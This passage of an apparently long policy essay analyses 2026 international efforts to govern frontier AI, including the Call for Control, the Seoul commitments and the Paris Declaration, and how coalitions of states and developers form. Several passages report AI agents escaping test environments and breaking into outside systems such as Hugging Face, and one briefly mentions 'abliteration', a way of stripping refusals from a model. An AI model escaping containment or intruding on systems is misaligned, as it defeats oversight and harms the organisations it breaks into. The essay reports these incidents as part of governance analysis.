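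The Call leaves the hardest questions for later. It doesn't create an agency or specify which thresholds would bring states together, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, it also doesn't ask anyone to slow AI development, even though several technology executives had just done so.

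The convenors' own statements went further than the text. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encourages UN members to act so that such institutions exist. The signatories had agreed only to "explore" one. Tallberg warns that whoever speaks for a group can present positions some way from the middle of the group's views, and this looks like a mild case.

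### Who signed

News reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the loosest total.

| Source | Count at launch | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Republic of Finland | 22 leaders from 20 countries | Names, including the Commission's president |
| Hindustan Times | 22 political leaders | Names |
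| The Straits Times | Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries | Countries, with the EU as one more party |
| The Jakarta Post | Leaders of more than 20 countries | Probably the EU as a country |

The official list, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 names. Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 states. Three of these states, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, signed through their foreign ministers. The Straits Times is wrong to call Singapore the only Asian country involved, since its own list includes Kazakhstan and two Gulf states. Describing the European Union as a signatory also overstates its involvement, because only eight of its 27 members signed.

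The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at launch, though apparently not all for the same reason. President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, so the American absence was unsurprising. But France's foreign minister asked the Security Council for an international framework two days after the launch, and in November President Macron convened his own coalition, which Finland and Norway joined. France may have preferred a text that it controlled. Japan and Britain also took part in Macron's meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister stressed afterwards that states could supervise models in different ways, which may reflect a more substantive reservation about common rules.

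Finland and Norway could publish without any of these governments because they hadn't required any particular signature. That probably helped them keep "mandatory" in the text, but it also means the states with the most control over frontier developers made no commitments.

### Did a crisis produce the agreement?

A Chatham House paper of March 2026 argued that agreement on AI needs a shock. Such a shock may have come that July. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

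The Call's preamble refers to them fairly directly, mentioning AI systems that got around the safeguards on their tests, used security flaws and broke into real-world systems. The sequence of events also fits the thesis. By the end of July, staff from several rival companies had issued a statement urging Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier AI on 14 September, and the Call followed a week later.

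But the incidents are only one possible cause. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Stubb had acted because representatives of AI companies had expressed concerns. Those representatives may have been thinking of July, or of what they expected from the next generation of models. In their statement, the staff singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them, which isn't what happened at Hugging Face. The UN debate, held every September, would also have given two governments interested in the subject a reason to act in any year.

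A comparison with the previous year gives the thesis some support. In September 2025 an open letter called for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Semafor named the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among its signatories, and described it as the latest in a series of appeals that felt like "experts screaming into the void". A year later serving heads of government, including the current Irish prime minister, asked for thresholds and verification. The July breaches are the most obvious explanation for why the subject had become respectable for people in office.

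No government that had opposed international rules is known to have dropped its opposition after the Call. The demand for mandatory testing wasn't met anywhere as a result of the Call, and the signatories set no date for the new institution. American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns the day before the launch, but the incident channel that their governments then announced was still mostly a plan in November. The channel may owe more to the July incidents than the Call does, since it addresses the same danger, though neither government has shown that it does.

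The strong form of the thesis fails because governments can reach a weak agreement without a shock, and a shock isn't enough to produce a strong one. Britain obtained the Bletchley text without any comparable incident, and the July incidents haven't yet led to a strong agreement. Those breaches may have been too small to count, but the thesis is impossible to refute unless its supporters say in advance how large a shock must be. A more modest version seems better supported, in which an incident gives a prepared convenor more willing signatories for a while but does much less to change a government that sees regulation as a threat to its industry.

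### Can middle powers lead?

Most of the Call's signatories are middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no leading frontier developer. Their supporters can point first to their position between the United States and China. Tallberg expects states to look for a chair without extreme preferences, and a country that isn't competing to build the best model comes closer to that than either rival. The UN made a similar choice when it had the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chair its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings, the Dialogue was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers.

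Middle powers can also prepare. Stubb describes the choice as one between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and prefers to cooperate. If the United States and China want common rules after an accident, they will need a text, a forum and people who know how to test models. A coalition that has worked on these for several years could supply them quickly.

The objection is that none of this gives convenors leverage over a developer in California or Hangzhou. They can only ask for sufficient access to a model. Many would also struggle to use that access, since the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group assessed were generally weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on institutions.

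In the critical-mass example, joining cost each state 5 and every member added 1 to everyone's safety, so twenty members would each have been 15 better off. But a state with no frontier developer may add only 0.2, and a serious agreement among twenty such states would leave each of them 1 worse off (4 − 5 = −1). If they reduced the cost to 3 by sharing evaluators, each would be 1 better off. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the second demand, on shared expertise and evaluation, may do more for a middle-power coalition than the institution that attracted the headlines.

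Some campaigners think the whole approach wastes time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks politicians are losing control of the firms, not of the technology. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

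Spielkamp is too quick to treat the two as alternatives, because a national prosecutor can't set up incident reporting among twenty countries. But he does identify a weakness in the claim that this coalition has no leverage. One signatory runs the Commission, which can already fine developers under the AI Act, and nine others lead EU states. They could have promised to use those powers to support their first demand. The Call contains no such promise, so its signatories have so far relied on persuasion even where they had enforcement powers.

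The next occasions for it come in 2027, when the UN Dialogue meets again in New York in May and Britain holds the G20 presidency. Britain intends to put AI high on the G20's agenda, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a British chair would face the Bletchley problem again. It also includes Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, which signed the Call and so have already asked for more than Bletchley gave them.

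## What role do AI developers play when they sign alongside states?

The Call for Control called for developers to give access to their models, but no developer had promised to do so. A convenor can secure that promise by getting companies to sign as well as states. However, a company signs only what it is willing to accept, so the convenor has to negotiate the terms with the companies it hopes to restrain.

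### What developers bring and what they get

Developers control the models that a coalition wants tested, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. They can also comply quickly, because a chief executive can order the testing directly, while a minister who signs a declaration on testing must then persuade a parliament or an agency to act.

The most visible gain for developers is reputation, since a company whose chief executive appears beside a president looks responsible whether or not it changes anything. Predictable rules are probably worth more in the long run, because they let a developer build one testing programme for many countries and know roughly who will pay if something goes wrong. In the version of the Paris Declaration published by the Government of the Netherlands, governments recognise a need to clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage partly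 "to provide AI companies with legal certainty".

Companies may also want their rivals to bear the same burdens. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to let outsiders test their models thoroughly. Testing reduces a developer's payoff by 2 through delay and staff time, but it makes accidents less likely, which is worth 1.5 to each of them. If only one tests, it also loses customers, worth 3, to its rival. If both test, each gets 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. Both would like an agreement to test, but a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 1.5 + 3 = 4.5.

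Signing a promise doesn't change that temptation unless breaking it carries a penalty. If a government imposes a fine of 4 on any developer that skips the test, skipping is worth at most 0.5, and testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company can sincerely want a law and still refuse to act alone before the law exists. It also shows why it matters which developers don't sign. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, as BetaKit points out, so OpenAI and Anthropic made promises there that some of their closest rivals did not.

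A less respectable reason for signing is to make a law seem less urgent. Legislators have limited time, and a signed promise gives a minister an excuse to work on something else. This motive is hard to prove because it is hard to show that a government would otherwise have written a bill. It also fits poorly with the companies that were publicly demanding stricter rules in September 2026, although a company can want a law in principle and still prefer it to be late or mild.

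Once companies sign, they have reasons to keep the wording vague. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that precise triggers for action expose a company's tradeoffs and limit its managers' discretion, while ambiguity preserves its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Precise triggers are also hard to set correctly, because one that goes off too easily produces false alarms and then pressure to relax the rule, while one that goes off too late lets harm build up unnoticed.

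Some vagueness may reflect real uncertainty about where the danger begins, but that uncertainty can be just as damaging. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

### The Seoul commitments

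Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, each company writes the safety framework that will bind it. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They were to publish all this in their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

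The promise not to develop a model depends on thresholds that each company chooses, so a company that sets them high or describes them loosely may never have to stop. The signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, which a company could do by reporting that none take part.

Still, Seoul provides the best evidence that developers have led a coalition. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's drew on work by the testing organisation now called METR. At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to have such frameworks, and four more joined later. Meta, Amazon and South Korea's Naver published theirs after signing. The European Union's Code of Practice then made a safety framework one of its main commitments for developers of the most capable models.

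The order of events fits the three-part test of leadership fairly well. The early developers had a working method, they made it public, and others took it up. But METR supplied some of the thinking, and the British government asked companies for written safety policies before Bletchley, then worked with South Korea to gather the signatures at Seoul. Without that pressure, the companies that came later might have published nothing.

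### Have companies kept their promises?

The fullest scores cover an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

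The study measures what outsiders can confirm, which is often less than what a company does. A company that scored zero for security may have protected its weights but kept quiet because details would help a thief. Still, a coalition that can't confirm whether a member has kept its promise must rely mostly on trust.

No public body has the job of checking the Seoul commitments. The closest thing to an assessment is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025), from the French organisation SaferAI. It graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

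These scores measure the quality of the written frameworks and don't measure whether companies follow them. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could keep every promise it made there and still score badly. The 52% is probably the most useful number because it suggests that most of these companies could improve considerably without inventing anything.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation weeks later. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2025) reported that a group of British parliamentarians considered this a violation of the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. It had labelled the first version "experimental", so the dispute was partly about what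 counts as deploying a model, which the signatories had not defined.

Anthropic, by contrast, changed its promise openly. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also committed the company to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about its risks.

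Its reasoning resembles the two-developer example, in which the company that tests alone does worst. Mengesha notices the same logic in Anthropic's transparency proposals, which would let a developer lower its safeguards if another had crossed a capability threshold without those safeguards. He favours conditional rules that everyone can see in advance, but notes that this one only loosens a commitment.

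The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the others promised to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. Anthropic can answer that it is free to revise its own thresholds. If that is correct, the Seoul text has a serious weakness, because a company can avoid breaking its promise by rewriting the document that defines it.

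### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France included a working lunch with business leaders on "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" (G7 Information Centre, 2026). *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules and standards. An unnamed source told CNBC that Dario Amodei wanted the coalition's members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and wanted China excluded.

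This was a more ambitious use of the developers' position than anything at Seoul. In the critical-mass model, outsiders have little reason to join unless members receive something that outsiders don't. Controlled access to the best models could be that reward, and only the developers can grant it. But the American order cutting off international access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, had come only a few days earlier, so the leaders at the lunch could reasonably doubt that Amodei could deliver what he proposed. Some of them were already worried about an American "kill switch", and joining an American-led coalition might have made them more vulnerable to it.

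Excluding China would have helped the companies commercially by steering chips and customers away from their Chinese rivals. They may also sincerely regard China as a security threat. Both motives lead to the same proposal, so the proposal is poor evidence for either.

The three executives may not have wanted quite the same thing. In remarks OpenAI gave reporters, Sam Altman asked for a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing" and serves as a venue for cooperation among nations. It is hard to see how standards could become globally accepted without China. PYMNTS relies on unnamed sources for all other remarks, and the exact views of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are especially unclear.

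Governments have taken up only part of the idea. CNBC's sources said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could play a lead role on standards. In September, however, he signed the Call for Control, which proposes an international institution. The United States, which the executives had asked to lead, showed little interest in doing so. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, in the week Carney signed, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

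The lunch may have had more effect on who was invited next. ABC Color describes President Macron's November meeting as a continuation of the contacts between political leaders and AI companies at Evian. Of the companies that PYMNTS names at the lunch, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia later signed in Paris, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce did not.

### Who signed the Paris Declaration?

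The French and Canadian governments agree that six states signed on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian list, and the German news agency dpa-AFX reports the same six states in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the Élysée. The Canadian list also includes ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and four other organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

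The Government of the Netherlands says all nine states on its longer list signed on 9 November, so it doesn't present Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as later additions. But the British and Japanese governments' accounts, as Libnanews summarises them, concern participation and technical cooperation, while Finland's president explicitly confirmed his support for the text. Six is therefore the safer count of states that signed that day. Japan's position is not quite settled, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names it among the first endorsers.

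Macron claimed more than either list supports. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had brought together about 50 people and obtained commitments "from everyone", although the United States had taken part without signing.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The declaration contains three commitments. Some duties fall on all the signatories, and others on developers or governments alone.

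| Commitment | All signatories | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Build on existing frameworks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Responsibility and accountability | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation, with qualifications; build shutdown mechanisms; work on internal governance | Recognise the need for laws that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage |
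| Information sharing, reporting and early warning | Recognise the value of aligned incident reporting; explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | No separate duty | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels |

The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that become more autonomous or escape control. The repository could hold test protocols, benchmarks and the results of stress tests. It might be the most useful part of the deal, because buyers and regulators could compare models that companies now describe in their own ways. Its usefulness depends largely on who decides which findings are "non-sensitive", because a developer that decides for itself can withhold the results that embarrass it most.

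Developers accepted the longest list of duties, but some are worded much more strongly than others. Their commitment to disclose known risks is unqualified, while their support for independent evaluation has several qualifications. The most troublesome is the reference to "existing practices and arrangements", because it makes a company's current conduct the benchmark. A developer that already gives evaluators early access would have to explain any reduction in it, but one that has never given outsiders access could argue that refusing them is its existing practice.

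The shutdown promise is firmer, and it extends to models that only a developer's own staff use. But the developers don't say what would make them shut a model down. They also can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for signatories that release open weights, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. For those models, the developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, for instance through "abliteration", which suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests. They weigh this danger against the benefits of open development and promise no specific measure.

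Governments gave up less than the companies did. Their clearest commitment is to protect whistleblowers, including company employees, who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. They recognise a need for clear liability law but don't promise to pass one. They and the companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents, so they could decide that it wouldn't.

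The declaration has no timetable or sanctions, and Libnanews notes that the Élysée's communiqué didn't supply them either. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that such a text would not work without regulators to follow it up. On the existing evidence, he is probably right about the weaker promises. A public repository might partly replace a regulator for the stronger promises, since journalists and rivals would notice if a signatory left its entries blank.

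According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the Élysée's list of participants includes no European Union officials, although the EU makes the rules on AI for its members. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is more specific about testing than the Paris promise on evaluation, so the promise added little for them in Europe. It could matter more in countries such as Bahrain or Canada, provided their authorities adopt standards for the companies to comply with.

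### The Dumfries House Principles

Developers took on even less at Dumfries House, where they advised on a text that nobody had to sign. Officials and academics also contributed to the Ditchley Foundation's draft, according to Kommersant's *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ*, citing the BBC. Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026) lists Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, among the guests due at King Charles's September meeting, so the British government had a chance to contribute from the beginning.

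LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that the companies "agreed" the principles. The Straits Times more cautiously describes the guidelines as developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The difference matters because the principles have no list of signatories, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Without one, a company can benefit from being associated with the principles and later say that it only took part in a discussion.

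The text also covers more than safety. ABC Color's summary includes principles on fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, satisfying work, and education for young and disadvantaged people. Under the principles, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom, and those with power must be accountable, whether they are individuals, companies or states. These demands are reasonable, but they don't assign anyone a task. The principle on rigorous testing, for example, doesn't specify who should test or who should act on the results.

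Attending required almost nothing of Google and Nvidia, which may explain why they took part here after staying out of the Paris declaration. But Nvidia may have stayed out of Paris because it mainly sells chips and so had less reason to join a declaration about the duties of frontier developers. Either company might also have objected to a particular clause in the Paris text.

The principles could still be useful in later negotiations. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. His officials could quote the companies' language about human control when they ask for something more specific. They could also quote George Osborne, a managing director at OpenAI and former British finance minister, who said that companies must let safety set the pace of progress, according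 to Kommersant.

### Do the companies write their own rules?

Critics say that companies in these coalitions regulate themselves and use the authority of governments to do it. Seoul supports this criticism most clearly, because each signatory chose the thresholds that would bind it. The Evian proposal would have combined safety rules with chip trade and the exclusion of foreign competitors. In Paris, the clause requiring companies to accept outside testing was among the most heavily qualified, although no public record shows who asked for the qualifications.

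The governments aren't neutral either. Shortly before the Paris meeting, Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, as Global News reports, and both Canada and Cohere then signed. A government that owns part of a developer shares the losses if strict rules delay the developer's products. Canada is also investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Karadeglija, and his organisation LawZero signed as well. Public money for safety research is easier to defend, but it also leaves fewer signatories fully independent of one another.

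The companies' defenders reply that nobody else can specify workable rules. Officials who have never run a frontier model may demand a test that measures nothing or set a deadline that nobody can meet. This argument is serious because Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group found weak technical capacity in most of the countries it assessed. Developers can also offer things that outsiders might not think to request, such as a way to shut down a model during training.

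The EU's Code of Practice shows that the reply is overstated, because most of the leading Western developers signed a text that independent experts had drafted. Outsiders can evidently write rules that companies will accept if the companies explain what is feasible. But the drafters left a lot to the companies, which still define how much risk is acceptable. They may have done so because the science wasn't ready, or because the companies would have resisted anything stricter.

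Defenders tend to treat how to detect a dangerous ability and how much danger the public should accept as one question. Detection is a technical question, and developers often know more about it than anyone else. But that knowledge gives them no special right to decide how much danger is acceptable, which is not a technical question. SaferAI also found that companies could raise their scores by copying one another, which weakens the claim that stricter frameworks would be unworkable.

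Mengesha's proposal would divide the work roughly as follows. A public authority would keep a register of dangerous scenarios chosen by an independent panel with changing membership. Each developer would file a dated plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. It could also post a bond, which it would forfeit if its own trigger was met and it did not act. Developers would still write their own plans, but they wouldn't choose the scenarios, and the authority could compare the plans to see which were vague.

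Nobody has tried this for AI. A company could file triggers so extreme that they would never go off, so the authority would need the expertise to recognise such triggers and incentives for companies to file better ones. Mengesha suggests access to public computing power, eligibility for government contracts or lighter regulation. All of these depend on a government being willing to favour the more careful company, even when the less careful one is its national champion.

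## Does it matter whether safety is argued for as an interest or as a duty?

Mengesha suggests rewarding careful developers with government contracts and lighter regulation, which appeals to their interests. A coalition can also argue that a developer owes the public a safe product, whether or not it gains by providing one. The framing is instrumental when a coalition justifies a rule by its benefits to those who adopt it, and normative when it justifies the rule as a duty, a right or a matter of legitimate authority. Governments can demand the same test for either reason, so framing matters only if it changes what they demand, who agrees or how long the agreement lasts.

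### Deciding by results or by role

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two logics by which people decide. Under the logic of consequences, a person asks which options she has and which result she prefers, while under the logic of appropriateness she asks what kind of situation she is in and what someone in her position ought to do. A minister deciding whether to allow an untested model onto the market could weigh the likely economic gain against the likely harm, and a new estimate of either might change her mind. If she instead concluded that a responsible government doesn't allow untested models onto the market, a new estimate would matter much less.

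These logics concern how people decide, while framing concerns the reasons they give in public. A minister may decide by weighing interests but justify the decision publicly as a duty, so a declaration is poor evidence of its signatories' motives.

An argument from interest can still be evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people who break one usually feel they have to explain themselves. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them.

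Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on keeping a norm separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain, though they may not always do so. Reading notes on adambrown.info, titled *Finnemore and Sikkink*, criticise as tautological their claim that slavery would have been impossible without a belief that it was appropriate. According to the notes, slavery is the evidence for the norm that supposedly produced it.

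Inferring a norm of safety testing from the fact that developers test would be just as circular, since they also test to please customers. Google's response to the British parliamentarians who accused it of breaking its Seoul promise is better evidence. The company insisted that it was honouring its commitments, when it could have replied that it owed nobody a safety document.

### How a norm spreads

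Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle for norms. Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a few governments, which mostly adopt the norm for domestic reasons. Women's suffrage, for example, began as a domestic demand in a handful of countries. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, a cascade may follow, in which other states adopt it under international pressure even if nobody at home is asking for it. Eventually people take the norm for granted and no longer praise anyone for complying.

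Disapproval can make joining worthwhile in the critical-mass example, where an outsider lost a net 4 by joining whatever the coalition's size. Suppose each member's disapproval lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. With n members, joining now changes an outsider's payoff by 0.5n − 4, which is −1 with six members, zero with eight and +1 with ten. The tipping point is therefore eight, and beyond it each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. If each member's disapproval lowers the payoff by only 0.25, the tipping point rises to 16. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the earliest members need some other reason to join, and why a norm can stall if nobody minds the disapproval.

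The 20 states behind the Call for Control are about a tenth of the UN's 193 members and don't include the United States or China, but that doesn't mean the effort must fail. Margarita Petrova examined the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. She argues that new norms can take off because of great-power opposition, as well as in spite of it, when campaigners and leading states promote them.

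The comparison slightly overstates the Call's potential effect. A state that joins a landmine ban can give up its own mines, but most of the Call's signatories have no frontier models to give up, so they have to rely on disapproval to influence foreign companies and governments.

### Holding governments to their words

A government may endorse a principle for selfish reasons and later find it hard to escape. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig calls the strategic use of norm-based arguments "rhetorical action". His case is the European Union's decision to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. Among the 12 members of what was then the European Community, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to commit early and firmly to admitting them. The applicants had little bargaining power. Trade with the EU made up about 40–65% of most applicants' total trade, while trade with the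 applicants averaged no more than 5% of the members' external trade.

The applicants and their supporters had a strong argument relative to their bargaining power. They pointed out that excluding new democracies was inconsistent with the Community's long-standing claim to be a home for Europe's liberal democracies. Members that expected to lose money or influence from enlargement could not threaten a veto without damaging their credibility. In March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten countries and began detailed negotiations with five of them. Even some supporters had selfish motives, including Britain's Conservative government, which apparently hoped that adding members would loosen the union.

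Besides shame, Schimmelfennig credits the European Commission's power to make proposals and the Council presidencies held by sympathetic states, which are the convenor's tools. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, a later collection of short essays on the theory, finds strong support for it but calls for a clearer account of its limits, partly because populist and non-liberal forces have grown stronger.

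Shaming works only on a government that needs the good opinion of a community it belongs to, and only if its earlier statements were specific enough to quote. At Bletchley, the United States and China both affirmed that frontier developers have a strong responsibility to ensure safety, including through testing. A Kenyan diplomat could quote that statement to either government. But neither risks losing its place in such a community, and the present American administration may feel little obligation to honour what its predecessor signed.

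Companies may be easier than states to hold to their public promises, because a regulator can enforce promises that would otherwise depend on shame. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC might be able to act if companies break the promises they made in the White House Accord. The signatories said they would carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required". That may have been meant as reassurance, but it makes it harder to argue later that the promise was only an aspiration.

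### Why the two framings appear together

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms and rational calculation are compatible. They describe "strategic social construction", in which people calculate how best to change what others want or consider proper. A campaigner can sincerely believe in a duty and still choose her words to collect signatures. For instance, the organisers of the 2025 letter on AI red lines wrote about losing meaningful human control rather than centring the letter on extinction, which they expected would put off heads of state and organisations.

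A drafter can also easily include both kinds of reason. A finance minister may sign for the growth and a human rights minister for the rights, without either having to delete the other's sentence. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the White House signatories combined both reasons in one sentence, which states that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust with customers.

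Interest and duty are sometimes hard to separate. Protecting citizens from a cyberattack is both in a government's interest and one of its basic duties. Common rules can be fair and useful to everyone who accepts them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) notes that states with weaker regulation might gain a competitive edge in some uses of AI, so a level playing field could be in the interest of all parties.

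### Four questions to ask of a text

A reader can compare the texts by asking the same questions about each. The scheme below is a synthesis and doesn't come from any of these scholars.

1. What reason do the parties give? A benefit to those who adopt the rule counts as instrumental, and a duty, right or claim of legitimate authority as normative. Where both appear, the code is mixed, with a note of which one introduces the demands.
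2. To whom do they owe the duty? The answer might be humanity, a country's citizens or a company's customers.
3. Who judges whether they have complied? It could be the party itself, an evaluator it has chosen, a public authority or nobody.
4. What do they demand, and how firmly?

"Trust" is the hardest word to code. It counts as instrumental if the parties want trust so that people will buy or use AI, and as normative if they think the public is entitled to trustworthy systems. Two people coding independently would probably disagree about some passages, so the codes are best read as interpretations supported by argument.

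| Text | Reason given | Owed to | Who judges | What the parties demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Mixed: "for the good of all", with an approach that "maximises the benefits" | Everyone | Each government for its own policies; nobody named for developers | Joint research and national policies; developers to be open about their plans |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Mainly normative, about inclusion: "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides" | The public, especially in poorer countries | Nobody named | Wider access and capacity; safety is one aim among several |
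| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mixed, led by the normative: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Society; countries that lack access to AI's benefits | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new international institution | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, exploring the institution |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Mixed, led by the instrumental: "builds trust with customers and the public" | Customers, the American people and the world | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's own board | Four layers of internal and external checks |
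| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Mixed, led by the instrumental: "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" | "citizens, businesses and institutions" | National authorities and outside evaluators | A common framework, disclosure, qualified support for evaluation, shutdown mechanisms |

These codes can change depending on which text is read. In the UK Government text from Bletchley, the signatories invoke human rights and the good of all, but they also want regulation to be "pro-innovation". Britain's one-line summary, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023), presents safety simply as the way to unlock AI's benefits, so a reader who saw only the summary would code Bletchley as instrumental.

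Whether a text argues for safety as an interest or as a duty doesn't predict how demanding it is. The governments at Bletchley acknowledged a strong responsibility but imposed almost nothing. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) appeals to the public interest, and 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, according to Business Standard. The signatories mostly meant fair access, which gives no particular reason to test frontier models, and a duty likewise leads to a safety rule only if it concerns safety.

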